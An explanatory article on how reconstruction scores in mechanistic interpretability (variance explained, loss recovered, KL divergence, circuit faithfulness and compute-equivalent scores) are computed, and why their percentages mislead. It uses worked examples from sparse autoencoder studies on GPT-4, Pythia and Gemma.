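# Interpreting partial reconstruction scores in mechanistic interpretability

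## What a reconstruction score is and how it is computed

A reconstruction score measures how much of a neural network's internal activity, output or performance an explanation of the network reproduces. The scores come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out which computations a trained network performs. Researchers usually report them as percentages. For example, an explanation might account for 80 per cent of the variance in a network's activations or recover 95 per cent of its loss.

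Developers design the procedure that trains a neural network, and the procedure adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights. This produces a network that works, but no explanation of how it works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) splits the task of explaining a network into three steps: divide the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test the hypotheses. Reconstruction scores measure how well the first and third steps succeed. A division scores well if the parts add back up to the original, and a hypothesis scores well if the network behaves the same way when it keeps only what is relevant under the hypothesis.

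### The model and its loss

A language model takes a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its standard grade is cross-entropy loss, the average penalty for the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\text{CE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(\text{token}_{t+1}\mid \text{text up to } t)$$

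The loss is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. It is 0 when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, 2 nats when that probability is 13.5 per cent, and 3 nats when it is 5 per cent. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats on every token. Lower loss is better, and each extra nat divides the typical probability of the right token by about 2.7.

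Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer has a long vector of numbers at each token position, called the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it through an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities. The numbers these steps produce on a given text are the model's activations. A reconstruction score is always computed on the activations from one site in the model. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) distinguishes sites by their content: the residual stream holds what has accumulated so far, while an attention or MLP output holds one component's contribution.

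### Sparse autoencoders, circuits, ablation and splicing

The obvious parts to study would be single neurons, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that looks for better parts. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

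$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each entry of the dictionary is a latent, with a fixed direction $d_i$ and an activation $f_i(x)$ that is zero on most inputs. In the standard version, training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$. The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity so that only a few latents are active at once. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer with 512 neurons. One latent in their 4,096-entry dictionary responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which that latent is active.

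The sparsity penalty makes reconstruction less accurate. Without it, a dictionary much larger than the activation vector could simply learn to copy its input. The Stanford web page *Methodological disaster zone* notes that such an SAE would reconstruct almost perfectly but wouldn't help anyone interpret anything. In practice, a useful SAE therefore leaves a remainder, $x-\hat{x}$, and the score measures how large it is or how much it matters.

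A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the cause of a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes a standard example from a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Given the text A B C A B, the model predicts C. One attention head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of C contains information about the preceding B. A second head, the induction head, uses the current B to find that information and raises the probability of C. A circuit describes how a behaviour comes about, while an SAE lists what is in the activations at one site.

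Ablation means removing a component's contribution to see what changes. The experimenter replaces its activations with zeros, with their average over many texts, or with their values on another text. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reports ablation losses for Pythia-2.8B, an open model whose normal loss on the paper's test text is 1.97 nats. Zeroing the MLP output at layer 4 raises the loss to 2.05. Zeroing the whole residual stream at the same layer raises it to 13.04, which is higher than the loss from guessing uniformly over 50,000 tokens.

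Splicing replaces an activation with the explanation's reconstruction of it. The experimenter runs the model up to the chosen site, passes the activation through the SAE, inserts the reconstruction, and runs the remaining layers. Any change in the output comes from the difference between the activation and its reconstruction, since everything else is the same. Zero-ablation is the special case in which the reconstruction is zero for every input.

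### Scores for activations, outputs and hypotheses

Activation scores compare the reconstruction with the original vector and go no further into the model. The basic quantity is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}, \qquad \text{variance explained} = 1-\text{FVU}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation over the evaluation text. The denominator, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains in a footnote, is the error that a constant guess would make, one that gives the mean activation for every input. An FVU of 0 is therefore an exact copy, an FVU of 1 is no better than the constant guess, and higher values are worse than the guess. (Usage varies: *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports as "explained variance" a formula that leaves out the mean.)

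Suppose the activations vary along only two directions, with variance 9 along one and 1 along the other. An explanation that reproduces the first exactly and holds the second at its mean has a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 1/10, so it explains 90 per cent of the variance. This score is the same whether the later layers ignore the second direction or depend on it heavily, because the formula doesn't include anything about those layers.

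Output scores bring the later layers in. Loss recovered compares the damage from a splice with the damage from an ablation at the same site:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{ablated}}-\text{CE}_{\text{spliced}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{ablated}}-\text{CE}_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats. Replacing its residual stream with an SAE's reconstruction raises the loss to 3, and replacing it with zeros raises it to 13, much as in Pythia. Loss recovered is (13 − 3)/(13 − 2) = 10/11, or about 91 per cent, because the reconstruction adds 1 nat of loss and zero-ablation adds 11. The typical probability the model assigns to the right token falls from 13.5 per cent to 5 per cent with the reconstruction, and to roughly two in a million with zero-ablation.

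A score of 1 means that the spliced model matches the original model's loss, and 0 means that the reconstruction does no better than the ablation. Some researchers ablate to the mean instead of to zero, which changes the score. Scores can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the score is negative when a reconstruction raises the loss more than zeros would. Rajamanoharan and colleagues got scores above 1 at one site in Gemma-7B because replacing the activations there with their mean lowered the loss on their text.

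Loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution $P$ of the original model with the distribution $Q$ of the spliced one, over all tokens $v$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Suppose the original model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the spliced model gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the first token is correct. Both models have a loss of 0.51 nats on that token, but the KL divergence between them is 0.22 nats. Average loss can also stay the same when a splice lowers the loss on some tokens and raises it on others. KL divergence is never negative, so it cannot cancel across tokens in this way. It has no upper limit, however, so it must be divided by a baseline to give a percentage.

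Hypothesis scores apply to circuits and other claims about which components matter for a behaviour. The experimenter first chooses a measure $M$ of the behaviour, such as how strongly the model favours the right answer over a particular wrong one. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is then the share of $M$ that survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[M(\text{model with all but } C \text{ ablated})]}{\mathbb{E}\,[M(\text{full model})]}$$

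Barez and colleagues call this ratio sufficiency and pair it with necessity, the share of $M$ that is lost when the experimenter ablates $C$ itself. If $M$ is 4 for the full model, 3.2 for the circuit alone and 0.4 for the model without the circuit, the circuit is 80 per cent sufficient and 90 per cent necessary. If a model has two redundant circuits for the same task, each could be fully sufficient but not at all necessary.

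Interchange tests check a more specific hypothesis, namely that certain components carry a certain piece of information. Imagine a claim that a few attention heads carry the country when a model completes "Paris is in" and "Rome is in". The experimenter copies the heads' activations from the Rome run into the Paris run and sees whether the answer moves from France to Italy. With $M$ as the model's preference for Italy over France, the recovered effect is

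$$\frac{M(\text{Paris run with Rome activations})-M(\text{Paris run})}{M(\text{Rome run})-M(\text{Paris run})}$$

If the preference is −5 in the Paris run, +5 in the Rome run and +3 after the swap, the components recover 8/10 of the difference. Barez and colleagues warn that the ratio becomes erratic when the preferences in the two runs are nearly equal, because the denominator is then close to zero. Causal scrubbing is a related method that resamples every activation that should be interchangeable under a hypothesis.

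### Why the percentages are not comparable

These scores do not measure how much of a model researchers understand, even though they appear to be on the same scale. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) collect figures that people have cited for the unexplained part of language models. They conclude that the figures are not interchangeable, because some are fractions of activation variance, some of weighted attribution paths and some of judged prompts. The attribution paths come from circuit tracing, which replaces a model's MLPs with more interpretable substitutes and draws a graph of influence from the input tokens to the output. Whatever the substitutes fail to reproduce goes into separate "error nodes". The table lists three of the figures Shi, Li and colleagues collected alongside the loss recovered by Bricken and colleagues' 4,096-latent dictionary.

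| Reported figure | Share of what | What 100 per cent would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 79 per cent, one-layer model (Bricken and colleagues) | The extra loss from zeroing the MLP | The spliced model has the original's loss |
| At least 65 per cent, Claude 3 Sonnet (Shi and colleagues) | The variance of activations in a middle layer | The SAE copies every activation exactly |
| 61 per cent, an 18-layer model (Shi and colleagues) | Paths from input to output, weighted by strength | No path runs through an error node |
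| About a quarter, Claude 3.5 Haiku (Shi and colleagues) | The prompts that the researchers tried | The researchers find every resulting explanation satisfying |

The 65 and the 61 are close, but one measures squared distances in a vector space and the other counts routes through a graph. No formula converts one into the other. The last figure is a judgement that the researchers who made it called hard to quantify precisely.

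Two scores for the same graphs can give different impressions. Shi and colleagues compared two kinds of substitute for the MLPs in the 18-layer model. The share of weighted paths free of error nodes rose from 0.37 with the older kind to 0.61 with the newer, while a second score, which counts single connections instead of whole paths, rose only from 0.78 to 0.80. The average path also shortened from 3.7 steps to 2.3, and a shorter path has fewer chances to meet an error node. If each step avoided error independently, the share of error-free paths would be about 0.40 (0.78 to the power 3.7) with the older kind and 0.60 (0.80 to the power 2.3) with the newer. By this rough estimate, shorter paths would account for nearly all of the rise in the first score. The two scores alone therefore don't show whether the newer substitutes are much better or only slightly better, because that depends on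 whether shorter paths are themselves an improvement.

### Five claims that a percentage might support

People usually quote a reconstruction score to support a claim about the explanation, and good evidence for one such claim can be poor evidence for another. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes an activation in words and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description. During the usual training for reconstruction, the descriptions became more useful for predicting the behaviour of the model being explained, but they also gained more unsupported details. At least five claims need to be separated.

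1. The explanation predicts the model's outputs. Sharkey and colleagues set a high bar here: they count knowledge of a mechanism as understanding if it lets people predict behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach other practical goals. A score averaged over a sample of text is evidence about text like the sample.

2. The explanation preserves the model's ability, so that the spliced model can still do what the original could. An average over tokens is a weak test of this. If a skill matters on one token in 10,000, and a splice raises the loss on those tokens from 0.1 to 10 nats, the average loss goes up by 0.001 nats. On the 11-nat scale of the worked example, the ruin of that skill costs a hundredth of a percentage point.

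3. The explanation names the real mechanism, meaning that its parts correspond to things the model itself uses. Bricken and colleagues have evidence of this kind for particular latents. When they switched off the latent for Arabic script, the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. That evidence comes from interventions on single latents, and they lean on it to argue that their 79 per cent measures something real. The percentage could not have established it alone.

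4. The explanation is nearly complete. Bricken and colleagues are wary of this reading of their own figure, since they expect a long tail of features in which each further slice of loss takes more latents to explain. Their dictionaries fit that expectation. Going from 4,096 latents to 131,072, a factor of 32, cut the unrecovered share from 21 per cent to 5.5, a factor of about four.

5. Nothing dangerous lies outside the explanation. This is a claim about what the remainder contains, whereas the scores measure its size or its average effect. A behaviour that appears only under conditions absent from the evaluation text adds nothing to the numerator or the denominator of loss recovered, and the score would be the same with or without it.

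## The baseline and the scale behind a percentage of loss

An explanation affects only the numerator of loss recovered. The denominator depends on the model, the site and the kind of ablation. With zero-ablation at layer 4 of Pythia-2.8B, the denominator is 0.08 nats for the MLP output and 11.07 nats for the residual stream. An SAE whose reconstruction added 0.04 nats to the loss would recover 50 per cent of the loss at the MLP output and 99.6 per cent in the residual stream.

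Multiplying the unrecovered share by the gap between the original loss and the ablated loss converts a score back into nats. A score of 95 per cent, for example, means 0.004 nats of added loss at Pythia's MLP and 0.55 nats in its residual stream. Readers can do this calculation only if they know both losses. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, has criticised the loss recovered metric partly because papers do not always give both.

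### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Replacing the whole residual stream with zeros gives the later layers the same input at every position. Their attention heads can only average identical vectors, so the model predicts the same next-token probabilities at every position in every text. Mean ablation has the same effect if the mean is taken over all positions, because that mean is also one fixed vector. A fixed prediction has the lowest loss when it matches the overall token frequencies.

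Pythia does worse with an all-zero residual stream than a uniform guess would, because its later layers never received such an input in training. In the earlier example, the original model has a loss of 2 nats, and zero-ablation raises it to 13. If a model that knew only token frequencies had a loss of 7.5 nats, half of the 11-nat gap would lie between zero-ablation and that model. A reconstruction would then score 50 per cent if it only let the model predict tokens by their overall frequency. To score above 90 per cent, it only has to keep the loss below 3.1 nats.

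Resample ablation replaces activations with ones from another text. The later layers get realistic inputs with the wrong information, so the model confidently predicts what would have come next in the other text. Cross-entropy loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Averaging the predictions from many resamples into a single distribution would give a loss no higher than the average loss of the separate predictions, because the penalty $-\ln p$ is a convex function of the probability.

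A toy model reads one of two equally common prompts, the first always followed by token A and the second by token B. It gives the right token a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11 nats. Splicing in an explanation raises the loss to 0.30 nats. The table shows how the splice's score differs under three baselines, assuming plausible behaviour for each ablated model.

| Ablation | What the ablated model predicts | Its loss | Loss recovered by the splice |
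|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | A and B at 0.5 each, on both prompts | 0.69 | 67 per cent |
| Resample | As normal half the time, and as for the other prompt half the time | 1.20 | 82 per cent |
| Zero | A at 0.99 and B at 0.01, on both prompts | 2.31 | 91 per cent |

Some researchers who use zero-ablation have doubts about it. Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda, who helped develop the gated SAE, a variant that computes which latents are active separately from how active they are, discussed the baseline with Leo Gao of OpenAI on the AI Alignment Forum, under the announcement of their preprint, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024). Conmy explained that the team had kept zero-ablation mostly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work. It was also a little easier to describe, since using a mean baseline requires specifying which text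 the mean comes from. Nanda called the zero baseline "pretty sketchy" and preferred the mean, above all for the residual stream.

Nanda also pointed out that the choice did not affect the paper's main result, that gated SAEs beat standard ones. Two SAEs at the same site share a denominator, so the one with the lower spliced loss gets the higher score under any baseline. Loss recovered can therefore be used to rank SAEs at one site, even though its absolute level means little. Rankings of different components are less reliable, because zeroing one component may do unusual damage while replacing it with its mean does not. The post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* describes such a case with attention heads.

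### GPT-2 as an explanation of GPT-4

Gao objected to the zero baseline in the same discussion. He argued that GPT-2 would probably recover 90 per cent of GPT-4's loss by this measure, although it obviously explains only a tiny fraction of what GPT-4 can do. On the scale used above, if GPT-4 had a loss of 2 nats and zero-ablation gave 13, any model with a loss of 3.1 would score exactly 90 per cent. The smallest GPT-2 has a loss of about 3.3 nats on web text like its own training data, which would give it 88. The comparison is rough because the two models split text into different tokens, but only a large error would matter. GPT-2 contains no information about GPT-4's internal workings, so a proposed explanation can score near 90 per cent without explaining any of them.

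In *Dmitry's Koan*, Dmitry Vaintrob makes the same argument with a much simpler model than GPT-2. An n-gram model predicts the next token by counting which tokens have followed the last few in a large body of text, without a neural network. Vaintrob's baseline is a transformer with random weights, and he writes that n-grams of up to three or four tokens explain almost all of the difference in loss between that baseline and a Llama model with 80 billion parameters. Elsewhere he says "the majority" of the loss, which is probably the better description. A random transformer guesses almost uniformly, so its loss is about 10.8 nats. If the Llama model's loss were 2 nats, an n-gram model with a loss of 4 nats would recover 77 per cent of the difference.

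Unlike the GPT-2 case, the n-gram case could involve a real finding, because large language models may well contain circuits that track n-grams. But it would be a mistake to read the score as the share of the model that those circuits account for. Vaintrob notes that the n-gram model does worse than GPT-1, or even a much smaller transformer, and suggests judging a model's quality on something like a logarithmic scale instead.

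### Measuring loss in training compute

Equal reductions in loss do not correspond to equal gains in ability. A model reduces its loss from 10.8 nats to about 7 by learning which tokens are common, and much further by learning which tokens tend to follow each other. The abilities that reduce the remaining loss include handling grammar over long distances, recalling facts, doing arithmetic and following the plot of a story. Each affects relatively few tokens, but together they make up most of what people value in a language model.

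Scaling laws put numbers on how much harder the later steps are. The best known is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022. It gives the loss of a model with $N$ parameters after training on $D$ tokens:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The constant $E$ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and its training data become, because text is partly unpredictable. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations. If developers split a compute budget $C$ between parameters and tokens in the best way, the two other terms shrink together and the law becomes

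$$L(C) = E + k\,C^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Hoffmann and colleagues' fit has $E = 1.69$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, which makes $\gamma$ about 0.154. Lowering the loss from 5.0 nats to 4.5 and lowering it from 2.5 to 2.0 raise loss recovered by the same amount, but with these constants the first takes about 3 times as much compute and the second about 500 times as much.

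The compute-equivalent score uses the law in reverse. It is the share of the original training compute that would give a model the same loss as the spliced one. Solving the law for $C$ at both losses and dividing gives

$$\frac{C_{\text{spliced}}}{C_{\text{original}}} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{original}}-E}{L_{\text{spliced}}-E}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

The constant $k$ cancels, and the ablated loss does not appear at all, so nobody has to choose a baseline.

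If a model has a loss of 2.0 nats, a zero-ablated loss of 13 and a spliced loss of 2.2, its loss recovered is (13 − 2.2)/(13 − 2.0), or 98 per cent. The compute-equivalent score uses the loss above the irreducible loss, which is 0.31 nats for the original model and 0.51 for the spliced model. The ratio 0.31/0.51 is 0.61, and raising it to the power 1/0.154 gives 0.039, so the spliced model is as good as one trained with about 4 per cent of the compute.

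That figure depends heavily on the constants. Epoch AI, a research institute, refitted the law in 2024 to data recovered from the original paper and got an irreducible loss of 1.817 and a compute exponent of about 0.178. With these values, the same splice corresponds to 1.6 per cent of the compute instead of 4 per cent. The higher irreducible loss alone would lower the figure to 0.8 per cent, and the larger exponent alone would raise it to 6 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other losses, keeping the zero-ablated loss at 13.

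| Original loss | Spliced loss | Loss recovered | Compute-equivalent, 2022 constants | Compute-equivalent, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.2 | 98.0 per cent | 40 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 2.0 | 2.02 | 99.8 per cent | 67 per cent | 56 per cent |
| 2.0 | 2.2 | 98.2 per cent | 4 per cent | 1.6 per cent |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 90.9 per cent | 0.009 per cent | 0.003 per cent |

A 0.2-nat increase in loss is equivalent to removing about 60 per cent of the training compute from a model at 3.0 nats, and more than 95 per cent from a model at 2.0 nats. Loss recovered is 98 per cent in both cases. The same percentage therefore corresponds to much greater damage in a stronger model, which is a problem for researchers who develop methods on small models and hope to apply them to large ones. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions has the same weakness, since a strong model can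 lose many of its internal mechanisms and still predict common tokens almost as before.

The two fits agree closely for the weaker model but differ by a factor of two or three for a strong model with heavy damage. The strong model's loss is close to the irreducible loss $E$, so the result depends on the small difference between them, which is 0.31 nats under one fit and 0.18 nats under the other. A compute-equivalent score for a strong model is therefore best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

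### What sparse autoencoders have scored

The best-known measurement comes from OpenAI, which trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the network. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) reports that splicing in the SAE raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The paper also gives the zero-ablation score for the same splice, in a footnote and "for completeness", as 98.2 per cent. Readers who saw only that score would probably think the SAE was nearly finished.

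Even the 10 per cent overstates how much people could explain, because it counts every latent, whether or not anyone can interpret it. Gao and colleagues applied a stricter test to GPT-2 small. They used an automatic method to describe each latent as a set of short token patterns, with wildcards, meant to predict when the latent was active. They then ran the model on the predicted activations instead of the real ones. At best, the result beat a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it. The patterns left most of what the SAE had reconstructed unexplained. Such patterns are crude explanations, so a better method would score higher. But the loss due to the SAE is separate from the loss due to the explanations of its latents, and most published scores include only one of them.

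Bushnaq treated OpenAI's figure as the best one reported. He guessed that most other SAEs would fall between 1 and 10 per cent, or lower, and wrote that he would be quite surprised by 50 per cent on any model that wasn't tiny. He extrapolated these estimates from scaling curves because he found most papers' scores hard to convert.

OpenAI's 10 per cent was still the standard example a year later, when Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) cited it in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* as the reason for their own work. They report plain losses, which can be roughly converted to compute. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, had a loss of 2.476 nats on their text, and their standard SAE at layer 12 raised it to 2.60. By the Chinchilla constants, reaching the higher loss takes about 39 per cent of the compute needed to reach the lower one, and by Epoch AI's constants 38 per cent.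 Gemma's training text and tokens differ from Chinchilla's, so the conversion could be far off. Still, it suggests that Bushnaq's range was too low for SAEs on small models, where the same increase in nats corresponds to a smaller reduction in compute.

Chen and colleagues then tried to reduce the damage by changing the language model instead of the SAE. They added small corrections to the model's weight matrices, trained to bring the model's predictions with the SAE in place closer to its original ones. This lowered Gemma's loss to about 2.55, which corresponds to roughly 55 per cent of the compute by either set of constants. On a family of public SAEs for the Gemma models, the method closed between 30 and 55 per cent of the gap in loss.

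For those public SAEs, the researchers corrected only the layers after the SAE. They froze the SAE, and its input activations did not change, so its reconstructions stayed the same while the later layers learned to use them better. Any score based on loss would have gone up, although the explanation captured no more of the original activations than before. The improved score also applies to the altered model, so somebody who wanted to understand the original Gemma could not use it.

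All these figures are for a single SAE. Tracing a circuit through a model takes SAEs at several layers at once, and the damage then grows quickly. Chen and colleagues measured it in Llama-3.1-8B:

| SAEs inserted at once | Loss | Loss after correcting the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.55 | 2.45 |
| 5 | 9.88 | 2.94 |
| 7 | 7.83 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 9.89 | 3.36 |
| 15 | 11.00 | 5.78 |

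With five SAEs, the uncorrected model does worse than one that predicts from token frequencies alone. Seven SAEs did less damage than five, but the two sets sat at different layers, so the result depends on which layers the SAEs occupy as well as on how many there are. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that replacing several layers together can produce interactions that the layers' separate behaviour does not predict. Good scores for individual layers therefore do not guarantee a good score for a circuit that runs through all of them.

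The length of the test passages also affects the score. Joseph Bloom trained his public SAEs for GPT-2 small on passages of 128 tokens. On passages up to that length, they kept the model's loss below 3.6 nats, compared with its normal 3.3. On longer passages, the SAE at layer 1 raised the loss to about 6. Gao and colleagues used 64-token passages in all their experiments, and acknowledge that these may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour to appear.

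### Objections to the compute-equivalent score

Conmy raised two objections when Gao proposed the measure in the forum discussion. First, it takes a lot of work to calculate, because it requires facts about smaller language models that can't be obtained from the SAE alone. Second, it varies with where the SAE is spliced in. Splicing one into an attention layer hardly affects the loss, an MLP splice affects it more, and a residual-stream splice affects it most. He concluded that the measure would be a useful alternative to loss recovered, though one that takes more work, and not a replacement. Nanda liked the idea but thought it would be "a pain" to get the scaling laws precise enough, and the gap between the 2022 and 2024 constants supports that worry.

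Gao replied that the smaller models take little compute to train compared with the large one, and that many series of models already include them. OpenAI had a series that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. This comparison is harder for outsiders studying a model with no smaller relatives, such as GPT-2 small. They can compare its SAEs with another family, such as Pythia, where a rise of 0.3 nats is roughly the difference between the 2.8B model and the 410M model, which is nearly seven times smaller. But the two families use different training text and tokens, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

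On the choice of site, Gao replied that every reconstruction score has this problem, because different parts of a model contain information of different importance. Conmy then withdrew the objection, noting that one could always rescale the compute figure. Pythia's layer 4 MLP shows why rescaling is necessary. With that MLP's output deleted, the model's loss still matches that of a model trained with 20 per cent of the compute, using the Chinchilla constants. This is twice the score of OpenAI's SAE on GPT-4, even though nothing has been explained. If an SAE halved the increase in loss, the figure would be 42 per cent. Rescaled so that 20 per cent counts as zero, the SAE's score would be (42 − 20)/(100 − 20), or about 28 per cent. However, rescaling again requires an ablation baseline, and therefore a choice between zero, mean and resample ablation.

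The score is also ambiguous because training methods improve, so a developer today could reach a given loss with less compute than the original developer needed. The comparison is clear only if the smaller model uses the same training recipe as the larger one. Two models with the same loss also need not have the same abilities. A spliced GPT-4 might keep facts that no small model knows while failing at something every small model can do. The score measures the size of the damage in units that are easier to interpret than nats, but someone has to use the damaged model to find out what it has lost.

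A more basic objection is that many uses of SAEs do not need a competitive loss. A researcher who wants to detect one kind of output, or steer a model towards it, needs a few good latents rather than a faithful copy of the whole network. This is a fair reply to the claim that a low score proves an SAE useless, but it is less convincing as a defence of the SAE as an explanation of the model. Almost any decomposition reconstructs well on a narrow enough set of inputs. For example, a single latent pointing in the same direction as one activation vector can reproduce that vector perfectly without explaining anything. Good reconstruction across varied text is some evidence that the latents match quantities the model uses in its computation, and a large loss of compute weakens that evidence.

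### Choosing how precise an explanation should be

Vaintrob argues that demanding 100 per cent would also be a mistake, even though 98 per cent can be far too lenient. His "koan" is that a neural network can be interpreted only at a given scale of precision. No sensible explanation would account for everything in a trained network. The network contains noise from its data, from the particular sample it saw and from the randomness of training, and it approximates smooth functions with whatever pieces its architecture provides.

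Demanding an explanation of everything that lowers the loss would not help either. Networks often have spare parameters, which they can use to memorise individual training examples, and each memorised example lowers the training loss slightly. Testing on new text excludes some of this memorisation but not all. Vaintrob imagines a quotation from an obscure piece of fan fiction that a few dozen people have posted online. The quotation will probably appear in both the training and test text, so a circuit that memorises it improves the test loss. Few people would say that understanding a language model requires understanding that circuit.

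He therefore proposes to choose a level of loss, weaken the model until it has that loss, and test the explanation on the weakened model. The amount of weakening can range from none, which leaves the full model, to enough to produce a random network. The experimenter measures the loss at several points in this range to find the one that matches the chosen loss.

Vaintrob suggests choosing how much loss to add by comparing the model with a much stronger one. For example, he calls the difference in loss between Claude 2 and a future Claude 5 a natural scale for experiments on Claude 2. If Claude 2 had a loss of 2.3 nats and the stronger model 2.0, the scale would be 0.3 nats, and an experimenter would weaken Claude 2 to about 2.6. Vaintrob would count a behaviour as general, and not mostly memorised, if it survived that much weakening. He has since acknowledged that most current experiments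 would need a much rougher scale.

There are many ways to make a model worse. Earlier checkpoints from training are an obvious choice, but Vaintrob expects them to keep the wrong things, since models often pick up narrow tricks before they learn general methods. His "natural degradation" instead samples weights at random from those that lie near the trained weights $w^*$ and have the chosen loss. A known algorithm, Langevin sampling, can do this approximately. A common form of it repeats the step

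$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(\beta\,\nabla L(w_t) + \kappa\,(w_t-w^*)\Big) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta_t$$

The term with $\nabla L$ pushes the weights towards lower loss, the term with $\kappa$ pulls them back towards the trained model, and $\eta_t$ is random noise. Lowering $\beta$ gives the noise more influence, so the experimenter can lower $\beta$ until the average loss reaches the target. Vaintrob estimates that this takes an amount of compute somewhere between fine-tuning the model and retraining it.

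This kind of sampling tends to destroy memorised details first. Suppose one circuit needs 10 precisely set weights and lowers the loss by 0.1 nats, while another needs 1,000 and lowers it by 0.001. Far more settings of the weights break the second circuit than preserve it, and breaking it hardly affects the loss, so a random sample will almost always lack the second circuit and will usually keep the first. Vaintrob describes the procedure as approximating the most compressed version of the model's algorithm that still achieves the chosen loss.

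The final step is to test the explanation. Vaintrob's example is a finding that a transformer gathers the context it needs in its early layers, so that the late layers only process what is already there. The evidence came from copying activations from one prompt into another, which itself increases the model's loss. On the full model, researchers can't easily tell whether that increase reflects a gap in the explanation or only missing minor details. Vaintrob would repeat the experiment on versions of the model degraded by different amounts. If the loss after copying matched the loss of one of these versions without copying, the explanation would be complete at that level of precision. A result such as "complete down to 2.6 nats" would be more informative than a percentage because it gives the level at which the explanation stops working.

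Vaintrob presents this as a suggestion and lists several doubts about it. Fine-tuning changes a model's loss in unpredictable ways, which makes the scale hard to apply to chat models. Some models could lower their loss just by adjusting the size of their largest outputs, with no change in their knowledge. He is not sure that loss is the best measure of precision, and mentions that Bushnaq has been looking at the size of circuits instead. A single number also can't fully describe how general a model's circuits are, since two degraded models could have the same loss even if one keeps a few very general circuits and a few memorised ones while the other keeps many moderately general ones.

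The test also runs on a degraded version of the model, so its result applies to the full model only if the full model still uses the circuits that survive in the degraded one. The procedure discards whatever has little effect on the average loss, including rare but serious behaviour.

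## What variance explained means in statistics and in a model's activations

Unlike loss recovered, variance explained does not require choosing an ablation, because its baseline is always the mean activation. Statisticians have long used the same quantity, which they call $R^2$ or the coefficient of determination, and some of them have a low opinion of it. Their objections also apply to neural networks, especially the one about outliers, because a few extreme activations account for nearly all the variance in many language models.

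### The law of total variance

The variance of a quantity $Y$ is its average squared distance from its mean. It is also the average squared error of somebody who guesses the mean every time, and no other constant guess does better. Knowing a second quantity $X$ allows better guesses, and the law of total variance splits the variance of $Y$ accordingly:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}\,[\text{Var}(Y\mid X)] + \text{Var}(\mathbb{E}\,[Y\mid X])$$

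The first term on the right is the variance that remains, on average, among cases with the same $X$. The second is the variance of the group averages, one for each value of $X$. The share of variance that $X$ explains is this second term divided by the total.

Suppose half of a grower's seedlings grow in sand, where they average 10 cm, and half in loam, where they average 14 cm. The variance within each soil is 4 cm². The two averages are each 2 cm from the overall mean of 12 cm, so the variance between soils is also 4 cm². The total variance is 8 cm², and soil explains 50 per cent of it. "Explains" means only that knowing a seedling's soil halves the average squared error of the best guess at its height.

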